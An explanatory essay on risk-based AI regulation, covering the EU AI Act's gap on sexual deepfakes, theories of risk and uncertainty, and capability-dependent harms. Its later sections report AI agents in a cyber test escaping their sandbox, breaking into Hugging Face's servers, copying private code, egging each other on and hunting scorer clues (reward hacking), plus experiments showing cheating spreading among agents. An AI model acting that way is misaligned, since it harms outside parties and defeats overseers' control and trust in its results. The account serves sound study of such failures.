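# Governing harms that appear only as AI systems become more powerful

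## How AI came to be regulated by risk

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, start from risk. Legislators or company staff name the uses of AI, or the abilities of AI models, that could do serious damage. They sort these into categories and set rules for each, ranging from a ban to no duties at all. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example. Regulators of food, medicines, chemicals and banks used similar methods for years before anyone applied them to AI. The reasons for this approach are mostly good, but its weakness is that somebody has to write the categories in advance.

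In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, put the number at 6,700 or more over 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The EU's AI Act already banned some practices, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases from scraped photographs, but it did not ban tools that undress people in images. In March the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed to members of the European Parliament that the Act did not even ban apps that generate images of child sexual abuse, as The Irish Times reported in *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026).

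The EU then added the missing ban. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as part of a wider package of amendments (European Parliament, press release *AI Act*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the pictures appeared. It carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

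Sexual deepfakes were already a familiar complaint by then, and the Commission could call the pictures "clearly illegal" and open a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. On The Next Web's reading, the AI Act's drafters failed to foresee how soon capable image tools would reach the general public and how easily people would abuse them. Harder cases are possible, in which the harm itself is new.

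### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is actual or potential damage to a person, a group, an institution or the environment. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Grok's editing feature was a hazard from the day xAI released it, and the humiliation of a woman whose altered picture went round her school or office was a harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The AI Act defines risk in almost the same way, as Ebers (2024) notes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

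A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. Models stop being frontier models as more capable ones are released, sometimes within a year.

Risk-based regulation means rules whose strictness depends on the risk that regulators take a system, a use or a capability to pose. That sounds as if the risk figures settle what to do, and they don't. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made the point with an invented example in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019). A regulator can choose only one of four options, and knows all the numbers:

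| Option | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Risk (probability × size) | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator who targets the worst possible harm picks A, one who targets the biggest risk picks C, and one who wants the most benefit for the money picks D. All three can truthfully call their decision risk-based. Coglianese prefers "risk-informed", because regulators use the analysis to inform a decision that they ultimately make by value judgement. The choice is easier in this example because every probability is known, whereas for a new AI capability the probabilities are often unknown.

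### Where the method came from

American lawmakers supplied some of the earliest models of regulation by risk. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) starts with the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. It set a zero-tolerance rule for any food additive that research showed might cause cancer, without requiring an estimate of how many cases the additive would cause. The Food and Drug Administration similarly reviews evidence of a medicine's safety and efficacy before licensing it for sale. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before regulating it, which meant quantifying the danger and weighing it against the benefits. Regulation by risk has since drawn on both approaches, either keeping a product off the market until someone shows it is safe or allowing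 its sale and assessing its risks and benefits.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation in Britain to the 1990s, when policy makers thought that too many rules were holding industry back. The approach appealed partly because low-risk firms would get less attention. In 2005 a government review led by Philip Hampton recommended it to every British regulator, and it later became a statutory duty. It spread abroad largely because regulators copied one another. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, describe how Australia's financial regulator borrowed from the Canadian and British ones, and how Dutch and Indonesian regulators then borrowed from Australia's. Environmental and food agencies also borrowed frameworks from one another.

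After the financial crisis of 2007–9, many people concluded that risk-based supervision, at least in Britain, had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banks. Black and Baldwin wanted to keep the method, but they wanted regulators to apply it less mechanically, combine it with other tools and watch for change, since otherwise they would "apply yesterday's controls to today's problems". The method that legislators adopted for AI therefore had a respectable history but also at least one very large failure, in a field with far better data than AI has.

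### Why legislators chose it for AI

Proportion was the official reason. A single set of strict rules for all AI would burden a spam filter as heavily as a program that screens job applicants. The AI Act's preamble calls for rules that fit the "intensity and scope" of the risks, and Ebers ties this to a principle in the EU's founding treaties: the Union may not do more than it needs to do to reach its aims. In the short form, the higher the risk, the stricter the rules. (A technology industry association, CCIA Europe, supported that paper, and its members have an obvious interest in proportion.)

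Another reason to regulate was that a rule about design or testing can prevent an injury, while a court normally steps in after someone is hurt. Such a rule can also fix a fault for everyone at once, without waiting for individuals to find out that they have a claim.

That matters because many people harmed by AI would have trouble bringing a case, for several reasons that Kaminski lists. The systems are opaque, which makes it hard to show what caused the damage, and experts are expensive. The programmer may not have been able to foresee the output, which weakens a claim of fault. Some of the damage is small for each person and large only in total, and some hasn't happened yet. Kaminski gives the example of a program that American health systems and insurers used to select patients for extra care. Researchers reported in 2019 that it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and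 that Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The error cut the number of Black patients selected by more than half. Patients the program passed over probably received no refusal, so they would have had nothing to take to a lawyer.

Still, regulating AI by risk was a choice, and other lawyers would have chosen differently. Kaminski points out that the health-care injuries were concrete and could be treated as wrongs to particular patients. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues for liability focused on what goes into a system, especially its data, rather than on the huge range of harmful outputs it might produce. It also describes advance restrictions on a technology as a historical exception, citing nuclear power and human cloning. That seems too strong if one counts medicines and food additives, though it is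 fair about whole technologies. Kaminski, who has called for risk regulation of AI, also warns that this approach assumes the technology will be used and aims only to make it safer.

### Where risk categories now appear

The AI Act has four tiers of risk. It bans practices with "unacceptable" risk, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, requires some transparency about limited-risk systems, and leaves the rest alone. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. After the 2026 amendments, the high-risk duties will start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

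Early proposals in the United States, such as the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, dealt mainly with biased or inaccurate decisions about ordinary people. State legislators have since turned to catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk that a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

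The companies' own frameworks classify models by capability, whereas the EU mostly classifies AI systems by use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets capability thresholds in advance in areas such as cybersecurity, and the company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches one.

### Three things people mean by "risk-based"

Arguments about risk-based regulation go wrong partly because, as Fry finds, neither scholars nor officials have agreed on a definition of the term. In arguments about AI, three uses of it cause most of the confusion.

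Regulating by risk sometimes means that lawmakers list dangerous uses and assign duties according to where a system falls on the list. The AI Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses work this way. A company can read such a list to see which duties apply to it, and a court can apply it. But Kaminski warns of "cliff effects", where two similar systems fall on either side of a line and one carries heavy duties while the other carries none. A use missing from the list also stays off it until someone amends it, as happened with Grok.

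Other people have in mind a process that a company must run. The company looks for risks in its own product, estimates them, reduces them and repeats this for as long as the product is in use. The American standards agency NIST published a voluntary guide to such a process in January 2023, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a similar process. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour this management-based approach because they think fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI. A process can in principle catch a danger that no legislator thought of, but it depends on the company looking hard and acting on what it finds, often with no outsider able to check. Kaminski is sceptical that companies will do so.

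Scholars of regulation often use the term in a third sense. For Black and Baldwin, risk-based regulation is a way for an overstretched agency to decide where to send its inspectors. The agency settles what it is trying to protect and how much failure it can tolerate. It then scores firms by the danger they pose and how well they control it, and divides its time accordingly. An agency that can't inspect every firm already chooses among them, and this method makes the choice explicit. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, Julia Black recalls a legal services regulator who reviewed the pattern of inspections and found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms at the seaside.

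Kaminski divides risk regulation differently, into four models. These include formal cost-benefit analysis and the public impact statement that American environmental law requires before a big project. She finds that AI rules draw mostly on company risk management and a light version of central oversight, and much less on public scrutiny.

One law can combine different meanings of regulating by risk. The new EU ban on undressing tools is an item on a list of prohibitions, but it also requires a process. According to Mondaq, providers may not market an image generator unless they build in adequate safeguards against such pictures. Regulators are hardly allocating effort by risk yet. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that in June 2026 only eight member states had named a market supervision authority, and that an official in Luxembourg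 said her agency could not enforce the Act until parliament passed a national law.

Critics who say risk-based regulation can't keep up with new models are usually talking about its lists, while defenders who call it flexible are usually talking about its processes, so both can be right.

### How fast the models are moving

AI models kept changing while the EU was adding one line to its list. In the spring of 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos because it feared hackers would use it, and thirty members of the European Parliament wrote that the EU was "ill-equipped" for such tools, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, The Free Press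 Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

In December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, a job they had expected to finish several years from now.

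Everyone could see this gap and almost everyone deplored it, yet closing it took eleven months. That is not obviously slow for legislation, but it is slow compared with how quickly AI models change, and the next gap may be harder to see. Three questions follow. The first is why lists written by informed people miss harms that arrive a year or two later, and whether the fault is in the lists or in the whole idea of regulating by risk. The second is whether anyone can spot such harms early enough to act, by forecasting them or by testing the models. The third is whether governments should aim only to keep AI from doing damage, or should also ask whether people's lives are going well with it.

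## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The regulator in Coglianese's example knew every probability. Regulators of new AI models seldom do, and they may not know what could go wrong at all. That is awkward, because the standard way to compare dangers is to multiply:

expected loss = probability × severity

If a hazard could end in several ways, the analyst does this for each outcome and adds up the results.

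Suppose hazard A has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. Its expected loss is $20 million a year. Hazard B would cost $100 billion, but experts can say only that its yearly probability is between 0.001% and 1%, so its expected loss is between $1 million and $1 billion a year. B has a larger expected loss than A if its probability is above 0.02%, but nobody knows whether it is. Hazard C is something nobody has thought of, so it adds nothing to the estimated total loss, however bad it is.

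Insurers handle hazards like A every day. Economists and statisticians have argued for a century about whether B and C differ from A in kind or are only harder to handle.

### Bottles, fires and factories

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) distinguished hazards like A from hazards like B. Frank Knight, an American economist, wanted to explain why businesses make profits when competition should push prices down to costs. Chance alone could not explain it. Some champagne bottles burst in every cellar, but the proportion hardly changes, so the producer treats breakage as a cost, like labour, and includes it in the price. The owner of a single building cannot do the same with fire, but an insurer who covers thousands of buildings can.

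Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. The odds for a perfect die can be calculated without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the odds of a fire that way, but can estimate them by counting past fires. A manufacturer considering a large factory extension can do neither, because there are too few similar decisions to count. The manufacturer can only form an estimate and then judge how far to trust it.

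Knight used "risk" only for probabilities that people can calculate or count, and called the rest "uncertainty". The AI Act uses "risk" more broadly, so "measurable risk" is a clearer name for Knight's sense.

People who cite Knight often draw a sharper line between risk and uncertainty than he did. He accepted that nothing is absolutely unique and that a determined statistician could count successful and failed factory extensions, though he doubted that anyone would act on the result. He also conceded that when only one case is at stake, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to what a person does. In one sentence, he mentions something like hazard C, events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that it is hardly fair to call failing to foresee them an error of judgement.

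### Four states of knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, gives hazards like C a place of their own. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, separates what people know about outcomes from what they know about probabilities, and gets a grid:

| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
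| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

The top left cell covers measurable risk. A hospital that has run one version of a scan-reading program on 50,000 patients can count the tumours the program missed. That count is a fair guide to how many it will miss next year, if neither the program nor the patients change much.

A terrorist group using an AI model to help make a biological weapon is an example of uncertainty. The harm is clear, but there is no series of past attacks from which to estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Having a language model made little difference to whether their plans would work. RAND reported this result in 2024, and it concerns the models of that time.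 It can't be used to estimate the probability of success with a stronger model or for more patient attackers.

Under ambiguity, people disagree about what an outcome means. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night. A parent may see an addiction and the teenager may see the only friend who listens. Better usage statistics won't settle this, because nobody disputes the three hours. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) treats disputes over what counts as a benefit or a harm as a form of ambiguity. Such disputes can outlast the event, so waiting does not help either. The expected-loss formula fails here because people don't agree on the severity of the loss, which the formula multiplies by its probability.

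No one can give a present-day example of ignorance, because naming it would mean they were no longer ignorant of it. Stirling's past examples include the hole in the ozone layer and BSE, or "mad cow disease". In both cases, analysts missed the way the damage came about, rather than simply putting its probability too low.

With AI, such surprises are most likely to come from what people do with a general-purpose model after its release. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where a new drug may damage the liver more often than its maker expected, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to record it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count side effects. They argue that for AI, nobody can yet list all the events that would need a probability. This suggests that risk becomes measurable partly because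 institutions agree on definitions and keep records for a long time.

In Stirling's grid, a hazard can involve more than one state of knowledge, and all four usually occur together. The hospital may know its scan reader's error rate to a decimal place but have no idea how ten years of using it will affect the hospital.

John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, classify uncertainty differently in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They call uncertainty "resolvable" if someone can look up the answer, like the capital of Pennsylvania, or describe it with known odds, like a spin of a roulette wheel. All other uncertainty is "radical". They care most about the many cases between a long losing streak at roulette, which is rare but calculable, and events that nobody could imagine. In these cases, people can partly describe what might happen but keep disagreeing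 about it. This seems to describe most arguments about AI well. For a regulator, though, "radical uncertainty" is too broad a term, because it covers both B, which requires finding evidence about a probability, and C, where somebody has to notice the hazard first.

### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians and economists think the distinction is a mistake. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which the person revises as evidence comes in. Having a degree of belief doesn't require a long record of past cases, so a rational person can always put a number on B. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this idea between the wars. Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage then helped to build it into economics, and by the 1960s Friedman was writing that Knight's distinction was not valid (Kay, in *Radical uncertainty*).

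Ramsey's argument was about betting. Suppose someone believes there is a 60% chance of an AI disaster this year and also a 60% chance of no disaster. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the disaster happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay back exactly $1, so the person loses 20 cents whatever happens. Bettors call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. To be safe from one, a person's beliefs have to fit together in the way that probabilities do.

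A Bayesian can therefore compare A with B. If every probability from 0.001% to 1% seems equally plausible, the average is about 0.5% and the expected loss from B is about $500 million a year. If each tenfold range within those limits (such as 0.001% to 0.01%) seems equally plausible instead, the average is about 0.145% and the expected loss is about $145 million. Both figures exceed A's $20 million, so someone with money to reduce only one of the two risks should probably choose B. Leaving B out of the comparison because it is "uncertain" would be a bad mistake, which is a point in the Bayesians' favour.

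Numbers also help people find out that they disagree. Stirling and colleagues, who oppose reducing everything to probabilities, note that formal methods of asking experts for figures can expose differences hidden behind a word like "negligible".

But the betting argument only requires beliefs to be consistent. Someone who puts B at 0.001% and someone who puts it at 1% are equally safe from a Dutch book, but they will want very different laws. The choice between $500 million and $145 million was also a choice about how to distribute probability without evidence. Kay similarly objects to simulations that repeatedly draw made-up numbers, because many guesses about the same thing do not add up to a probability distribution.

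His other reply to the betting argument is less convincing. He writes that rational people do not bet on most things and instead say "I don't know". A person can decline to bet on a horse race, but a government deciding whether to let a company release a model cannot avoid betting, because permission, refusal and delay are all bets.

The two sides also disagree about Knight. The economists LeRoy and Singell argued in 1987 that he had always assumed people act as if they had personal probabilities, which Kay treats as rewriting history. Knight's text supports each reading in part. He says that a businessman expresses an estimate as a fraction and feels toward it as toward any other probability, which is more or less what LeRoy and Singell claim. But he also says that it is "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. So Knight accepted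 these personal estimates but denied that they measured anything outside the person's head.

### "Something else"

Bayesians have an answer for C too. In a 1962 discussion reprinted on a philosophy of statistics blog (Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017)), the British statistician George Barnard objected to Savage that probabilities have to add up to one, which requires a complete list of the possibilities, and that nobody ever has such a list. Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else" and giving it a probability too.

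Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given the hypothesis "something else". Nobody can say, because the hypothesis is too vague to predict anything. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, was willing to set aside some small probability, ε, for ideas nobody had thought of yet. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

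Savage said the catch-all is workable provided that you can tell yourself in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. Most people can do that with a penny, but it is much harder with a new general-purpose model that millions of people will use for their own purposes.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, refine the earlier Bayesian theory by giving the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single one. When a new hypothesis is proposed, they split the old catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all. This is a sensible way to incorporate a new hypothesis, but somebody still has to think of it first.

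Suppose that a committee of experts puts a 5% probability on a serious AI harm next year that is on nobody's list. This estimate is one argument for precaution, and a government might respond by holding money in reserve or making sure that companies can withdraw a model quickly. But an engineer can't use the estimate to choose which test to run, and a legislator can't use it to draft a ban that a court could apply, because it doesn't identify the harm.

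Insurance is also hard to price when nobody knows what the harms will be. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, agrees that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance, and suggests that insurance may be a more constructive way to deal with them. Compensation after the event makes sense, because a court can award damages for an injury nobody foresaw. But an insurer has to set the premium beforehand. In the simplest model, it multiplies the number of incidents it expects by the average loss from each, and as Carpenter and colleagues point out, estimating the losses requires some idea of what could go wrong. An insurer could still offer to cover everything, but the premium would be largely a guess.

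### How much of the distinction survives

Measurable risk and uncertainty differ by degree, as Knight himself said. The degree depends on how much evidence supports the estimate. One more house fire hardly changes an insurer's estimate, whereas a single AI-assisted biological attack would overturn every existing estimate for that hazard. Estimates can be unreliable even when there is a long record. Stirling collected 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of risk assessment. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, but results across the full set differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Fry argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties and not "risks", since nobody can calculate the probability or the impact. Probability estimates may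 well be that poor, but that doesn't mean a regulator should do without them.

The distinction between B and C is sounder, because it affects what people can do. Once somebody has described a hazard, even badly, others can test for it and argue about its probability. Before then, they can only make general preparations. This distinction is also somewhat blurred, since a person can foresee that criminals will misuse a new model without foreseeing how.

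### Two awkward cases

Some harms are familiar to specialists but missing from the rules, as sexual deepfakes were from the EU's list of bans. Calling this ignorance makes little sense without saying who was ignorant and when. Stirling uses ozone and BSE to illustrate ignorance, but he has also written that dissenting voices gave early warnings of both before anyone had formally recognised them as possible risks. When someone already knows about a harm, regulators need better ways of hearing about it, which should be easier than anticipating harms that nobody has thought of.

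Other harms are foreseeable in kind but not in date or size. Kay and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, and their book came out in March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading. The same event can be close to a measurable risk when described broadly but hopelessly uncertain when described narrowly. Kay says it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. He may be right, but health ministries needed only a rough idea of the chance of a serious pandemic in the next ten or twenty years, and they could base that on earlier pandemics.

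The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December are one such case in AI. Both companies had foreseen that new standards would be needed, but not when.

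## Harms that depend on how capable a system is

A capability-dependent harm is one that AI can cause only once its abilities, or the scale of its use, pass some level. Criminals would cause such a harm if they used a newer model to exploit the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found. Those weaknesses existed before the companies trained these models, but as far as anyone knows, earlier models were not good enough to find them, so nobody could have used earlier models to exploit them.

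Some harms grow only because a system is used more. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines once in every 100,000 conversations. If people hold ten times as many conversations, about ten times as many will get the bad advice, but a regulator could have measured the problem in the first week. Other harms were possible from the start but went unnoticed. In 2019, researchers reported that an American health-care program was passing over Black patients, though the program had not become more capable.

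A rough test of whether a harm depends on capability is whether last year's model, with the same users and the same number of them, would have been unable to cause it at all. For harms that depend on scale, the test is whether half the users would have caused about half the harm, though some of these harms are not proportional to use. For example, applicants wrongly rejected by one employer's screening program can apply elsewhere, but if nearly every employer in a trade buys the same program, those applicants may be unable to work in that trade, which is worse than a larger number of scattered rejections.

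The capability level at which a harm becomes possible also depends on more than the model. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI Act's preamble on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The preamble links these risks to the models' capabilities and reach, and to other factors, including a model's autonomy and its access to tools.

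Whether a harm counts as capability-dependent can also change with how it is described. A single fake sexual picture does not count, because someone skilled with photo-editing software could make one long before Grok. Thousands of such pictures made in two days, mostly by people with no special skill, do count, because producing them required a tool that works from a typed request.

### Four kinds

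Misuse is the most familiar of these harms. A new AI capability can let people do damage they previously could not do or afford. For example, someone with little training could use a model to break into a hospital's computers.

Sometimes an AI system's own behavior causes harm that nobody intended. This matters more with AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own using software tools. A chatbot's bad suggestion usually has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can act on it directly.

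A third kind of harm comes from many systems or people interacting. Two shops might each use a sensible pricing program that responds to the other shop's prices, and the two programs together might push prices up even though neither shop asked for that.

Cumulative harm consists of many small effects, none of them serious alone, and may be the most common kind of large-scale risk. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic papers and sorted the systemic risks in them into 13 categories. They found that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. However, the review only recorded what scholars had written and did not judge whether the risks were plausible.

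One event can belong to several kinds, but the kinds are separated here because people would notice them in different places. An engineer who tests one model before release has a fair chance of finding a dangerous new ability or some bad behavior, but little chance of seeing what a thousand copies do together and no chance of seeing what ten years of use does to a profession.

### How steady progress can produce a sudden harm

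Many harmful tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one failure can spoil the whole attempt. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = pⁿ

For a task of 50 steps, small improvements in *p* make an enormous difference.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Longest task completed half the time |
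|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 60% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 95% | about 693 steps |

As a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, it can go from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it. Someone who tracks only the accuracy per step may conclude that progress is slowing down. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives that the length of task a model can complete grows hyperbolically as its accuracy per step approaches 100%. Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the tasks become about ten times longer.

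The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that one failure doesn't affect the next. Real agents can go back and correct mistakes, but an early mistake can also ruin everything built on it. Strong models still do worse on tasks with many steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for three-dimensional scenes where one event has to set off the next, and scores fell as the number of stages grew. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage tasks as on short ones. Its scores declined much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. So a harm may become possible because somebody writes better software around an unchanged model.

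Repetition can have the same effect. Even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would produce about five successes, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. People running one agent at a time would probably never see a success.

Longer tasks can also bring out behavior that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work for long periods. When staff tried it, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

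### The argument over "emergent abilities"

Researchers had argued for several years about whether AI models really gain abilities in sudden jumps as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published by Wei and colleagues in June 2022, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across several sciences, quotes this definition. Wei and colleagues tested models with prompts that contained a few examples of a task. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones did far better. Multi-step reasoning was one ability that seemed to emerge this way.

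*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. Many tests give credit only for a fully correct answer. If a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it does so about 60% of the time. The model appears to learn arithmetic suddenly when scored by whole answers, even though the probability it gives to each correct digit has risen steadily.

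Later work has not settled the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) covers two of the replies. Du and colleagues proposed comparing models by pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts text during training) instead of by size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the supposed new abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still treated the suddenness as contested. The disagreement now seems to be partly about what "emergent" should mean.

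Regulators can be surprised in either case. If an ability appears all at once, testing smaller models gives no warning. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, some measure would have shown the ability growing smoothly and given warning, but someone has to choose the right task and measure it before the harm occurs. The damage itself is also often all or nothing, just as a burglar who opens only nine of a vault's ten locks gets no money.

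### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test and whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. The company ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. It meant each agent to work alone, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

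Agents given apparently impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that a shared service for installing software could also carry messages, and that a previously unknown flaw in it gave them a way onto the internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Using these details and other previously unknown flaws, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

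*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The scale surprised the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer, because they expected it to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

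Several assumptions proved wrong at once. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and trusted it, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) was still describing the setting as "a highly isolated environment". In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs a human directing it throughout. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she at first wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were after the answer keys.

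Yet there had been warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the outage had not understood what the messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

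The intrusion depended on capability, since it required agents that could find several unknown flaws and combine them, but capability was only part of the cause. When OpenAI later reran this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it improved with the incident in mind, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The underlying behavior, earning the score without doing the task, was already known as reward hacking. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had published an example of a game-playing program that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. Few people would have guessed that hundreds of agents might do something similar on another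 company's servers.

Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She gives no scale for that distance, and she points out that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. METR's account covers only about a week, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the enormous transcripts.

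### Cheating that spreads among agents

During the attack, one agent held back because its task did not authorise it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this sort of influence in 17 controlled experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

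Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade any trick to get round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work, marked "accepted" or "rejected". These are the main results for the model that Vaid used most:

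| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record, still empty, and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

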